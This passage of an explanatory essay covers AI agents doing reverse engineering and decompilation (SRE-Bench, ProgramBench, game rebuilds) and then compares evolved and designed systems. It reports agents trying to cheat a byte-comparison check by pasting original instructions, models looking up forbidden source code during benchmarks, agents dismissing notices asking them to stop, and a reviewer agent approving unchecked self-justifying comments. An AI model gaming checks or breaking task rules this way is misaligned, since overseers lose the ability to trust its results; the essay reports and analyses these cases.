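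The programs include network software, games, file compressors, harmless imitations of malware, and firmware, the built-in software of a device. Each binary comes with six automatically scored tasks. For a compressor, the investigator gets only the half that packs files and has to write the half that unpacks them. For a game, the investigator has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. For the imitation malware, the investigator has to write a tool that undoes everything the program did to a computer without harming other files.

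The investigators were AI agents, language models that choose and run tools on their own. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) distinguishes static analysis, which examines a program without running it, from dynamic analysis, which observes it as it runs. Agents on SRE-Bench could do both, using tools that included Ghidra and a debugger.

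Sixteen of the programs came in 16 versions each. Eight versions covered every combination of three choices: whether the compiler optimised the code, whether the symbols stayed in, and whether the binary included the library code it used (static linking) or loaded it separately. The other eight added protection against analysis. The three firmware programs came in two versions each. In total, there were 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks. The table shows how much of its score each model lost when one property changed.

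| Change to the binary | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Four weakest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | 17–41% |
| Static linking | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Little |
| Symbols removed | Nothing | 10–15% | 10–15% | 50–71% |
| Protection added | 2% | 47% | 94% | Left near zero |

Protection combines obfuscation with active defences. A protected program generally keeps its code encrypted until needed, interferes with debuggers, and runs some of its code in a private instruction set, but it still does the same job. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, averaged 5.33 of the six tasks on unprotected binaries and 0.32 on protected versions of the same programs. A protected binary contains more information, but the additions are unrelated to the program's purpose. The drop in score directly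 shows that the difficulty of understanding a program doesn't depend only on what the program does.

The effect of protection also depends on the investigator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well on protected binaries as on unprotected ones, though each point cost 1.5 times as much money. Each point cost 3.4 times as much for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9 to 35 times as much for weaker models that scored at all. Measurements of how much protection delays an investigator can therefore become outdated when the next model is released. Spence and colleagues also tried adding notices that asked AI agents to stop. Capable agents dismissed them in a single step, and in one configuration the notices helped agents find the protected code.

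The source language mattered less. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.24 tasks on programs written in C and 3.39 on those written in Go. One likely reason is that decompilers produce C-like code, whereas Go adds a lot of its own code to each binary. But Astra did best on Go and worst on C. This comparison is weaker than the others because the programs had to be written separately for each language.

Optimisation and linking had little effect on agents' scores. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that announced the benchmark, took this as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what code means. That doesn't follow, because an investigator who fully understood a program would also do equally well on both versions. Relying heavily on names is better evidence of shallow analysis. The weak models do this, but Astra scored practically the same with and without names.

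Kohli and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern on single functions. Correctness fell steadily from unoptimised to fully optimised code, while removing symbols made little difference to the better methods. A short function has few names to remove, and those methods used much smaller models. An agent with the whole program can also run it to check a guess.

### Size and familiarity

Spence and colleagues compared three compressors, each in the same eight unprotected versions, to test whether a program's size and secrecy mattered. The first was an original program of about 1,100 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 both solved every version, in seven minutes or less and for no more than $1.60 on average. The second was an established public compressor with about 200 lines changed. Both models also solved every version of this one, in about ten minutes and for less than $3.

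The third was one of the full-size private programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the eight versions at an average cost of $31, and GPT-5.5 solved three at an average of $24. Both took more than an hour and a half. A large program whose code was mostly in the models' training data was therefore nearly as easy to solve as a tiny program that wasn't in it.

This comparison covers only three programs, so it can't separate the effect of size from the other things that made the third one hard. That program was designed to combine compression methods in unusual ways and to calculate important constants as it ran, so that nobody could recognise them. Other SRE-Bench programs contain decoys, such as game code that resembles a hidden behaviour but does nothing special. Ordinary software rarely contains deliberate obstacles like these, which makes it easier to analyse, but it can also run to millions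 of lines. The benchmark is therefore more useful for learning what makes analysis harder than for estimating how long a particular commercial program would take.

### From 31.5% to 88%

At launch, the best agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, which fully solved 80 of the 254 binaries that produced a gradable result, or 31.5%. According to the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), it completed all six tasks for 66% of the network programs and 44% of the compressors. It completed none of the 64 games, although it found more than half of their hidden behaviours on average.

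*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the newer model, reports that Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt, far above the figure reported at Sol's launch.

The gap comes from different test conditions. For the launch table, every model ran in the same simple agent program, with its misuse safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. OpenAI's figures come from its research environment, where, according to Spence and colleagues, the models used OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, without those safeguards or limits. Nobody has reported how much each difference contributed. Reasoning effort also has a large effect. Without limits, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum. But the launch run also used maximum effort, so effort doesn't account for the gap.

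In the same row, OpenAI's table lists 12.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which matches that model's result under the public conditions. The row therefore makes OpenAI's lead look larger than a fair comparison would. Anthropic's later model, Opus 5.5, reached 82.1% in one attempt and 98.1% within four when it ran without safeguards or limits.

Under the public conditions, Astra succeeded on 149 of 181 gradable binaries, or 82.3%. It refused many of the others on safety grounds, and none of the games or firmware produced a grade. Counting every missing result as a failure lowers the figure to 57%, which reflects the public product's usefulness for such work more than the model's ability. However, the 82.3% excludes games, Astra's weakest category in the unrestricted trial.

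The 99.2% needs care too. Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 binaries:

| Successful attempts out of four | Binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

For 69 binaries, Astra produced both right and wrong answers. The benchmark's private grader can identify the right ones, but an analyst with an unknown program has no such grader. An analyst who chose one of the four answers at random would be right 88% of the time. Astra would do better if it could recognise its own correct answers, but Spence and colleagues haven't tested whether it can.

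### Working with a language model

An agent can solve a binary without helping anyone understand it. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied whether language models help people understand programs. They surveyed 153 practitioners in 2024 and 2025, then observed 48 of them, half novices and half experts, for 109 hours in total. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

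Each participant worked on two programs of about 430 and 460 lines, one with a language model and one without. They could use only static analysis. Afterwards they wrote an explanation of each program, which two researchers scored from 0 to 8. Participants earned points for identifying particular features, such as the encryption method or a flaw in how the program made its keys. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the time taken.

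With a model's help, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Their rate was then no longer statistically distinguishable from the experts'. Another passage in the paper seems to give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, so the true gain may be much smaller. The experts' rate did not change significantly. They spent less time on some standard algorithms, which the models recognised well, and more on two pieces of custom code.

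Participants who recovered more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better. Those that the model added directly increased the total by more than half but weren't associated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what a function does. Understanding may also come first, since it's easier to name a function once you know its purpose. But participants did better when they read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves, which fits the idea that the model helps most when the person still does some of the thinking.

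Three participants described a nonexistent security flaw that a model had suggested, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function in question. Overall, though, participants gave ten mistaken explanations with a model and ten without.

The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the agents in SRE-Bench. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and might help experts too. Better models might not change the result about names, because an analyst who is given a correct name can still skip working out why it's correct.

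### What a solved task leaves out

An agent can also produce the right answer without much analysis. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine older models on 88 puzzle programs, each hiding a piece of text called a flag. They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type, through recognising the algorithm, to producing the flag, and checked which stages each attempt reached.

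Claude Opus 4.7 found the most flags, solving 62% of the puzzles and reaching 56% of the stages on average. A version of OpenAI's Codex got furthest through the stages, reaching 62% on average, but solved only 45% of the puzzles. In some "shortcut" solutions, the agent produced the flag without any sign that it had understood the code. For one of the two puzzle collections, models could produce flags from the published descriptions alone, presumably from memory.

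Some of the apparent shortcuts may be grading errors, because another language model graded the stages that involve comprehension. Its grades matched a human expert's in 53 of 60 cases. In six of the seven disagreements, the expert found understanding that the model had missed. Four of the seven came from a single solved puzzle.

Because SRE-Bench is kept secret, agents can't rely on memorised answers, and some of its tasks require them to understand the program. The clean-up tool for the malware must change an infected computer so that only the harmful behaviour stops, and the relevant names and locations differ on every run. An agent that succeeds must have worked out cause and effect in at least that part of the program. But the score also partly reflects how well the agent understood the assignment. Adding one sentence about how the grader judged the clean-up raised Opus 5.5's overall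 result from 76.3% to 82.1%.

But six tasks cover a small part of a 17,000-line program. An agent can find every hidden behaviour in a game without working out how its shops set prices. The agent also doesn't have to explain anything, so even after a perfect score, its user may have a working decoder but not understand the file format.

None of these trials asked investigators to predict the effect of changing the program, although experimenters who hold the source code could easily check the answers. For example, if the 04 in the nine-byte function is changed to 00, someone with the decompiler's output can predict that the program will compare a different number with the second input, but someone who has worked out the customer record can predict that the shop will approve a sale whenever the customer's ID number is at least as large as the price.

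## Projects that rebuilt whole programs and operating systems

A program of 17,000 lines is small compared with Windows, which has tens of millions. Volunteers have spent more than thirty years rebuilding Windows without its source code, and fans have rebuilt whole old video games the same way. Nobody could give them the correct answers, so their progress has depended largely on how they could check their work.

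### Rebuilding Windows from the outside

Windows supplies thousands of functions that programs call to do basic tasks, such as opening a file or drawing a window. Wine, a project that began in 1993, supplies its own versions of these functions so that Windows programs can run on Linux. ReactOS, which began in 1996, aims to replace all of Windows, including its kernel, the core part that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. ReactOS takes much of its code from Wine.

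Wine took 15 years to reach version 1.0, in 2008. How complete it is depends on which programs a person wants to run. The Steam Deck, a handheld games console that runs Linux, uses a version of Wine to play thousands of Windows games. Some online games still fail, often because their anti-cheat software rejects anything but real Windows. ReactOS is much further from finished. Its developers still described version 0.4.15, released in March 2025, as alpha software, which people should test but not rely on. ReactOS has to work with drivers that manufacturers wrote for Windows, while Wine can rely on Linux to handle the hardware.

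Both projects start from Microsoft's documentation, which describes how to call each function but omits many details, such as what happens if a program passes a function a nonsensical value. To fill the gaps, Wine's developers write a small program that calls a function and checks the result, run it on several versions of Windows, and then run it on Wine.

Programs depend on how Windows actually behaves, including details Microsoft may not have meant anyone to notice. Many functions in 32-bit Windows begin with the bytes 8B FF, an instruction that copies a register onto itself. It has no effect but leaves room for Microsoft to patch the function while it is running. The Steam overlay, which draws messages on top of a game, looked for bytes like these before attaching its own code to a function. Wine's functions did the right job but began with different bytes, so the overlay failed. Wine's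 developers fixed this by adding a feature to the GCC compiler to produce the expected bytes.

Microsoft has had the same trouble with its own older versions. The game SimCity read memory it had just returned to the system. This happened to be harmless on Windows 3.1 but crashed the game on early versions of Windows 95, so Microsoft made Windows 95 recognise SimCity and manage memory differently for it. No specification of Windows would have mentioned this dependency. People rebuilding a system usually discover such dependencies only when a program breaks, so the last part of the work has no obvious end.

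Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows machines, shows how much people can learn about a program without examining its code. Andrew Tridgell began it in the early 1990s by recording the messages that computers on a network sent each other. He compared this to learning French by sitting in a café and noting what the customers say and what the waiter then brings. Recording captures only the requests that somebody happens to make, so Samba's developers also wrote tools that sent their own. One tried every possible command number on a Windows server and noted which ones the server didn't reject as unknown. Another sent the same random requests to a Windows server and a Samba server until their answers differed, then looked for the shortest sequence of requests that still produced the difference.

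In 2007, after a long European competition case, Microsoft agreed to supply its documentation of these protocols for a one-time payment of €10,000. The first version of Samba that could fully manage the users and passwords of a modern Windows network came out five years later. The documents helped, but building a working replacement evidently takes much more than a good description.

### Clean rooms

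Copyright protects a program's code but generally not what the program does, so people who rebuild commercial software try to show that they copied nothing. In clean-room rebuilding, one team studies the original and describes its behaviour, and a second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the built-in start-up software of the IBM PC. Wine uses a looser version, barring contributors from copying or disassembling Microsoft's code. In 2006 a developer alleged that parts of ReactOS came from disassembled Windows code, and the project spent years auditing its files.

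Because the two teams are kept separate, the second team may know its own program thoroughly and still have no idea how the original works inside.

In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, msuiche describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started with an empty folder and produced a kernel with Windows-style memory management, threads and processes. The kernel booted in an emulator and passed fourteen of the project's own tests. Those tests checked the kernel against its design, not against Windows, so they couldn't have revealed anything like the SimCity problem.

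### Matching one function at a time

Fans who rebuild games usually read the binary, which a clean room forbids. Many aim for a matching decompilation, source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. They need the compiler and settings that the game's developers used, because another compiler would produce different bytes even from correct source code.

FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the procedure. A tool first cuts the binary into pieces of data and assembly, the human-readable form of processor instructions. The project then rebuilds the original game from those pieces, so it has a working, matching copy from the first day. Volunteers replace the assembly with C, one function at a time, and check after each change that the result still matches the original.

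The code has to be split in the right places. In *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, gambiconf gives an example in which the AI agent Claude Code was splitting up a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. One function takes a number, reduces it to 9 if it is larger than 9, adds 1 and returns. Claude Code split this function before the addition. The first half therefore had no return of its own and continued into the second, so no C function could correspond to it. gambiconf writes that an agent asked to decompile such a fragment will "fail or cheat".

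A made-up function shows what matching demands:

```c
int total_score(int coins, int stars) {
    int bonus;
    int total;
    bonus = stars * 100;
    total = coins + bonus;
    return total;
}
```

When optimisation is off, IDO, the compiler used for many Nintendo 64 games, gives each variable its own place in memory, in the order the programmer declared them. In this function, `bonus` would get position 4 and `total` position 0. The instruction that stores the bonus might be AFB80004 in hexadecimal, where the final 4 is the position. A volunteer who declares `total` first would get AFB80000 instead. Players would see the same score, but the function wouldn't match until the volunteer swapped the two declarations.

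A match can recover accidental details of the original source that don't affect the game, such as the order of two lines, but not the names. A fully matching game can therefore consist of code that nobody has explained.

Decompiling a whole program used to take years. Volunteers published a decompilation of *Super Mario 64* in 2019, 23 years after the game's release, and a PC version followed in 2020. Ernicke reports in *Mission erfüllt* that the *GoldenEye 007* project began in November 2016 and finished the last of its 208 files in August 2026.

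### Agents that keep trying

The programmer Chris Lewis used AI agents to decompile two Nintendo 64 games, *Snowboard Kids 2* and then the original *Snowboard Kids*. Lewis describes the process in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. An agent takes one function, writes C for it, compiles it and compares the bytes with the original game's. If they match, it adds the function to the project. If it has made no progress after about ten attempts, it puts the function on a list of difficult ones and moves on.

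In the autumn of 2025, the matched share of *Snowboard Kids 2* rose from 20% to 25% in 75 days, then to 45% in the next 15, about twenty times as fast, according to a chart that Simon Willison describes. Lewis had switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but he had also begun running it unattended and giving it the simplest functions first, so the change of model accounts for only part of the speedup.

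The sequel, which has 2,995 functions, took 596 days in all, while the original game, which has 2,145, took 84. Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, warns against attributing the whole difference to AI, because he also had nearly two years of practice. He also needed experts, who helped with about 4.8% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that added matching code, and he says no amount of AI could have replaced these experts. He cites the 74-day decompilation of another Nintendo 64 game, *Pilotwings 64*, as evidence that a skilled human team can keep up.

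Lewis reports that the hard part was usually finding C that made the IDO compiler produce the right bytes, rather than working out what a function did. A tiny change in the source could alter which registers the compiler used throughout a function. Lewis and his agents wrote C that did roughly the right thing, then used a program called a permuter, which repeatedly makes small changes to the code and checks for a match. He told the agents to record every compiler quirk in a shared file, which made later agents better at the job.

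Progress like this disrupted the hobby. The website decomp.dev, founded in 2024, tracked matching projects and showed a progress bar for each. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy* (Koebler, 2026) attributes this to people taking volunteers' unfinished projects, completing them with AI and giving nothing back. It also reports that the progress bars, which had motivated people when every fraction of a percent took real effort, had turned decompilation into a "hollow numbers game". The site closed only partially. It removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects but kept tracking existing ones, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026).

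### Readable code that was wrong

In a 2026 project, Maurice Heumann and several collaborators used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 shooter over three months. They began without an exact test. Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*.

In the first month, three agents decompiled about 80% of the game while a fourth reviewed their work. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had misjudged the types of data that functions used, invented some logic and removed some that was in the original. For example, the original game read its settings directly from fixed memory addresses, but the agents replaced this with a lookup table that was orders of magnitude slower.

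The reviewer approved such things partly because the agents that wrote the code had added comments justifying them, and it accepted the comments without checking the original. Heumann also blames the goal. His team wanted a faithful copy that was also more modern and ran on more systems, so some departures from the original were welcome, but nobody had defined which ones.

The team postponed the modernising and added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned only pass or fail. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat it. One way to cheat a byte comparison is to paste the original instructions into the source file, which reproduces a function without decompiling it. By October the project had rebuilt 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann said the game was fully playable.

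The 80% figure from the first month is the share of functions that the agents had written, while the 83% figure from October is the share that have passed a test. About 16% of the functions are present but don't match. Some of those probably behave correctly, since swapping two declarations is enough to prevent a match, but the byte comparison doesn't show which ones.

Heumann put the total at 600 to 700 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. He estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them.

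### Programs that can be run but not read

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a program without reading its binary, which puts them in roughly the position of Samba's developers. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines. An agent gets the program's user documentation and a copy that it may run but not open. It has no internet access and must write a new program that behaves the same, in any language, within six hours and 1,000 steps.

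Another agent had written the tests in advance, with access to the source code. A typical program has 770 tests, each of which runs a command and checks the output. The rebuilding agent never sees the tests, but it can run the original program any number of times and compare the output with that of its own version.

When the benchmark launched in May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. A week later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve a program. It succeeded at two settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. Later in the year, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed the model in its title at 7% (14 of 200 programs), third among 66 models. The firm Vetto has since released a set of 50 tasks with extra controls against cheating and duplicated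 tests (*ProgramBench Vetted*).

These scores are far below those of the best agents on SRE-Bench, which could read the binary. Part of the reason is that a rebuilt program must pass every test to count. If it had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 tries. At 99.9% per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures come in clusters, because one missing feature fails many tests at once, so the true odds are better. Even with a score of 7%, the other 93% of programs may still be useful. On *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, AI systems also rebuilt some entire programs without their source code.

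Another reason is that many agents stopped experimenting when they could have continued. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically used just 17 commands on a program, and in about 40% of runs it never revised a file after writing it. But persistence alone was not enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands, more than five times as many as Opus 4.7, and did worse.

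When Yang and colleagues let four of the models use the internet, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, which the agents knew was against the rules. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are doubtful, but relying on agents not to cheat when they can is clearly risky.

The hidden tests also miss some code, running an average of about 80% of each program's lines in a sample of 100 programs. A rebuilt program can pass every test and still fail in the untested lines, or in tested lines on an input the tests didn't include. The faulty division by ten, for example, failed only for multiples of ten.

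### What made rebuilding feasible

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits three things besides better AI: an exact pass-or-fail test, years of groundwork by volunteers, and mature tools. The cases above support this, but the test can't be the main novelty, because volunteers had byte-for-byte comparison throughout the ten years they spent on *GoldenEye*. AI added the ability to try a function ten times, discard it and start on the next one, at any hour and for very little money. These repeated attempts are much more useful when a machine can check each one.

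Heumann's project is the best evidence that the test helped, because the same team worked on the same game before and after adding it. The comparison isn't controlled, since the later period was also longer, the team had narrowed its goal, and by TechSpot's count the number of agents eventually rose to 17. But a lack of effort doesn't explain why the early code was wrong. The agents had written plenty of code, but neither they nor their reviewer could tell the good functions from the bad ones, so adding more agents without a test would probably have produced more bad functions.

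The decompilation of *Snowboard Kids* relied on earlier work that was freely available. The IDO compiler ran only on obsolete computers until volunteers reverse-engineered parts of it and translated the rest to run on modern ones. Without that work, nobody could have tested whether any of the game's functions matched. Over a hundred pieces of the game came from Nintendo's standard library, versions of which were already online, and Lewis had to press his agents to start from those instead of working everything out again. Older automatic methods gave little help by comparison, and a script that ran an existing decompiler on 1,830 functions matched 17.

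Work on Wine and ReactOS is harder to speed up in this way. Their developers can't use a byte comparison, since they aren't supposed to copy the bytes, and they have no list of Windows' behaviours to check against. They can compare their results with those of Windows as often as they like, as an agent on ProgramBench can with its program, but they have to work out what to test. AI agents could run many more tests than volunteers have, so progress may well quicken. Biologists who rebuild genomes don't have an exact test either.

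### Does anyone understand the rebuilt code?

Rebuilding old code certainly takes less effort than it used to. TechSpot says that AI has also sharply reduced the effort of "understanding old code", but it is less clear that people understand it better, because the projects record matched functions and passed tests, which measure how well the code was reproduced.

There is some good evidence that rebuilding a program helps people understand it. The *Super Mario 64* decompilation revealed that Nintendo had compiled most of the game with optimisation turned off. Fans could predict that turning it on would make the game run faster, and when they recompiled it, the game slowed down less in its busiest scenes. A list of bytes doesn't provide the understanding needed to predict the effect of a change and then check it. Lewis hopes that decompiling *Snowboard Kids* will lead to similar understanding.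 Its fastest players have long wondered what determines a racer's speed and how the computer's racers choose their paths, and somebody still has to find the answers in the source code.

Rebuilding a program can also teach the rebuilder directly. Samba's developers came to know Microsoft's protocols well enough to report mistakes in Microsoft's documentation. Volunteers who spent years on one game learned it in much the same way, choosing names that recorded what they learned as they worked.

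When an agent matches a function overnight, no person comes to understand the code by doing the work. Naur argued that a program's theory exists in the minds of the people who built it, and a project run mostly by agents may finish without anyone having read most of the code. The notes that Lewis's agents kept for each other described how the compiler behaves, not how the game works. A model can add sensible names and comments, which help if they are right. But names supplied by a model had no measurable benefit for the analysts Basque and colleagues observed, and Heumann's first month of work produced code that was pleasant to read but described the game incorrectly. The byte comparison wouldn't have caught a false comment.

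Among the ProgramBench solutions that agents wrote from scratch and that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Shorter code is often easier to understand, but these programs were surely shorter partly because they lacked features. Agents also put nearly everything in one to three files and wrote far fewer functions than the original authors, and these tended to be longer. Someone who wanted to change one feature would therefore have fewer boundaries to help them find it. They might also learn nothing about the old program by studying the new one, since the two need to behave the same only on the tested inputs.

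Heumann's team had wanted to fix the game's bugs and security flaws and make it run on Linux, on Macs and in a web browser, but they put that work off. It would be a harder test for the project. A fixed function shouldn't match the original, so the byte comparison can't show whether a repair is right, and whoever makes the repair will need to know what the code was for.

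## Designed and evolved systems compared

Someone repairing a rebuilt game can assume that its original programmers had a purpose for each part and tried to keep the parts manageable, but a biologist can't assume this about a cell. Evolved systems may therefore be harder to understand than designed ones of the same size. Nobody has run a fair test of this, which would need many pairs of systems that do the same job, one evolved and one designed. The best evidence comes from comparing the wiring of real systems and from experiments that evolve circuits small enough to examine completely.

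### A bacterium and the Linux kernel

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, set the regulatory network of the gut bacterium *E. coli* beside the call graph of the Linux kernel, which maps the functions that each function calls on to do part of its work. The kernel had 12,391 functions, according to Zimmer (2010), in *Linux Versus E. coli*, and the bacterial network had 1,378 genes. (Zimmer gives 1,378 as the number of interactions, but the percentages below fit only if it is the number of genes.)

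The team used the same rule to sort the nodes in both networks into three levels. A master regulator controls other nodes and is controlled by none. A middle manager controls some nodes and is controlled by others. A workhorse controls no other nodes. The team also defined a module for each master regulator, containing every node it controls directly or indirectly. The results appear in slides by the senior author, Gerstein (2009), in *Biological Network Analysis*.

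| Measure | *E. coli* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators | 4.6% | 29.6% |
| Middle managers | 5.1% | 58.2% |
| Workhorses | 90.2% | 12.3% |
| Number of modules | 64 | 3,665 |
| Average overlap between two modules | 4.3% | 80.7% |
| Share of modules containing a node, on average | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Share containing the most widely shared node | 15.6% | 87.5% |

The bacterium's network is a pyramid, with a few regulators at the top and many genes under their control at the bottom. The kernel's is closer to an inverted pyramid, in which thousands of high-level functions call a small set of general-purpose ones. The most connected genes, such as *crp*, control many others, whereas the most connected functions, such as `printk`, which records the kernel's messages, have many callers.

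Overlap here means the number of nodes two modules share, divided by the number that belong to either. The averages imply that a gene belongs to about two modules and a kernel function to about 300, and that a module contains about 48 genes in the bacterium and about 1,040 functions in Linux. With an overlap of 81%, most of the kernel's high-level functions must eventually lead to largely the same thousand or so others.

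This makes Linux harder to change safely, because a fault in the most widely shared function could affect about 3,200 modules. But it may also make Linux easier to learn. Someone who has worked out what `printk` does can use that knowledge wherever the function appears, whereas understanding one of the bacterium's modules helps little with the next.

The two networks also change in different places. According to a summary from *Science* that Russ (2010) forwarded to a mailing list, Yan and colleagues looked for genes that persist across 200 bacteria and functions that persist across 24 versions of Linux. Workhorses persisted most in the bacteria, whereas Linux functions persisted at every level, but mostly at the upper two. Zimmer adds that old genes have changed little, while programmers have heavily rewritten many of Linux's old functions.

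Yan and colleagues explain these differences by two design principles. Programmers save effort by reusing code, and this works because they adjust the shared parts whenever something new depends on them. Mutations are random, so a bacterium in which everything depended on a few shared parts would often suffer serious damage, and selection therefore favours separate modules. This explanation is plausible, but the team compared only one bacterium with one operating system, so they can't rule out others.

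An arrow also means different things in the two networks. A function that calls another usually waits for it to finish and uses the result. A gene that regulates another changes how fast the cell makes the other gene's product, and the effect may take many minutes. More seriously, the bacterial network leaves out the cell's shared services. Ribosomes make every protein, but the network has no arrows linking each gene to the ribosome, whereas a call graph has an arrow to `printk` from every function that calls it. If biologists counted such services, nearly all the bacterium's modules would overlap, so part of the contrast comes from what the arrows record.

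Both maps are also incomplete. The 1,378 genes are about a third of the bacterium's total. The Linux map misses calls whose target is chosen while the program runs, which are rare in source code but can be very common in operation, according to The Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026). The same article counted 259,939 functions in the Linux kernel in January 2026, about 21 times as many as Yan and colleagues studied, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

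### Genes and packages that nearly everyone has

A second comparison found more similarity than difference. In *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, Pang and Maslov (2013) asked how often each component occurs across many systems. They used data on 44,283 gene families in 529 bacterial genomes, and records of which packages (the separately installable pieces of a Linux system) were installed on 2,047,796 computers.

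Most components were rare, and a small core was nearly universal. Outside this core, the number of components occurring with frequency f fell roughly as f^−1.62 for genes and f^−1.42 for packages. Pang and Maslov explain this pattern by dependencies between components. Firefox, for example, directly or indirectly requires 153 other packages, which must be installed with it. A package that many others need is therefore installed on almost every computer.

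The model adds components one at a time, without a designer or natural selection, and each new component depends on about D existing ones picked at random. In a network that grows to N components, one added when there were t ends up with roughly (N/t)ᴰ others depending on it. When D is 2, the predicted exponent is −1.5, between the two observed values. The core should then contain about √N components, because (N/t)² reaches its maximum of N when t = √N. For 44,283 gene families, that gives a core of about 210, while other biologists' estimates of the bacterial core range from 250 to 400.

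The model uses no information about what the components do, so its success doesn't show that genomes and Linux are equally easy to understand. An investigator can still use it to decide where to start, since the components that occur nearly everywhere are the ones on which most others depend. A difference that matters more for prediction is that Linux packages list their requirements explicitly, while a bacterium often has more than one enzyme that can make the same substance, so deleting an enzyme may have no effect even if another reaction uses its product. Pang and Maslov think this difference is why the correlation between a component's frequency and the number of others depending on it was weaker for enzymes (0.30) than for packages (0.47).

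The laboratory's announcement, *Researchers find surprising similarities between genetic and computer codes* (2013), says the theory wouldn't hold for Windows because Windows runs only proprietary programs. That is an exaggeration, since plenty of free software runs on Windows, but the point about sharing is fair. Bacteria share genes much as Linux programmers borrow each other's packages, while animals share genes far less.

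### Why separable parts help

A system is modular if it divides into units that work nearly independently. Suppose a system has 100 switches, each on or off. If any switch can affect any other, an investigator may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the switches form ten independent groups of ten, the investigator has only 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, to consider. Modularity also limits how far the effects of a change spread, so an investigator can predict those effects from the part that changed.

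A common measure of modularity compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance. For a network with L links,

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups, l is the number of links inside a group, and d is the total number of link-ends attached to its members. Two groups with four internal links each and one link between them give Q = 8/9 − 1/2, or about 0.39. Putting everything in one group gives 0.

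A high Q shows that there are boundaries between groups, but not what the groups are for. It also measures something different from the overlap that Yan and colleagues calculated. In *Evolution of a modular software network*, Fortuna et al. (2011) found that the packages of Debian, a version of Linux, became more modular over time through reuse of existing code. Conflicts between packages within the same module also increased. So reuse can produce overlapping modules among the kernel's functions and fairly distinct groups among packages.

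### Evolving circuits for changing goals

Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular designs, which lack clear parts. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* notes this for evolved neural networks, hardware and software, and says almost all such systems are hard to understand intuitively. Non-modular solutions greatly outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because some new connection between modules nearly always brings a small advantage.

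A design that is much harder to understand may be only slightly more efficient. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a simulation that searched for circuits to report whether x equals y and w equals z. The circuits were built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer would probably build two separate comparers with five gates each and combine them with two more, for a total of 12. The simulation found a circuit with 11 gates, the minimum possible, but it lacked the separate comparers that would have made it easy to read.

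In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that changing the goal could reverse this. They evolved circuits of NAND gates and scored each by how many combinations of inputs it handled correctly. In one version the goal stayed fixed. In another they switched it every 20 generations between goals built from the same smaller tasks, such as

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

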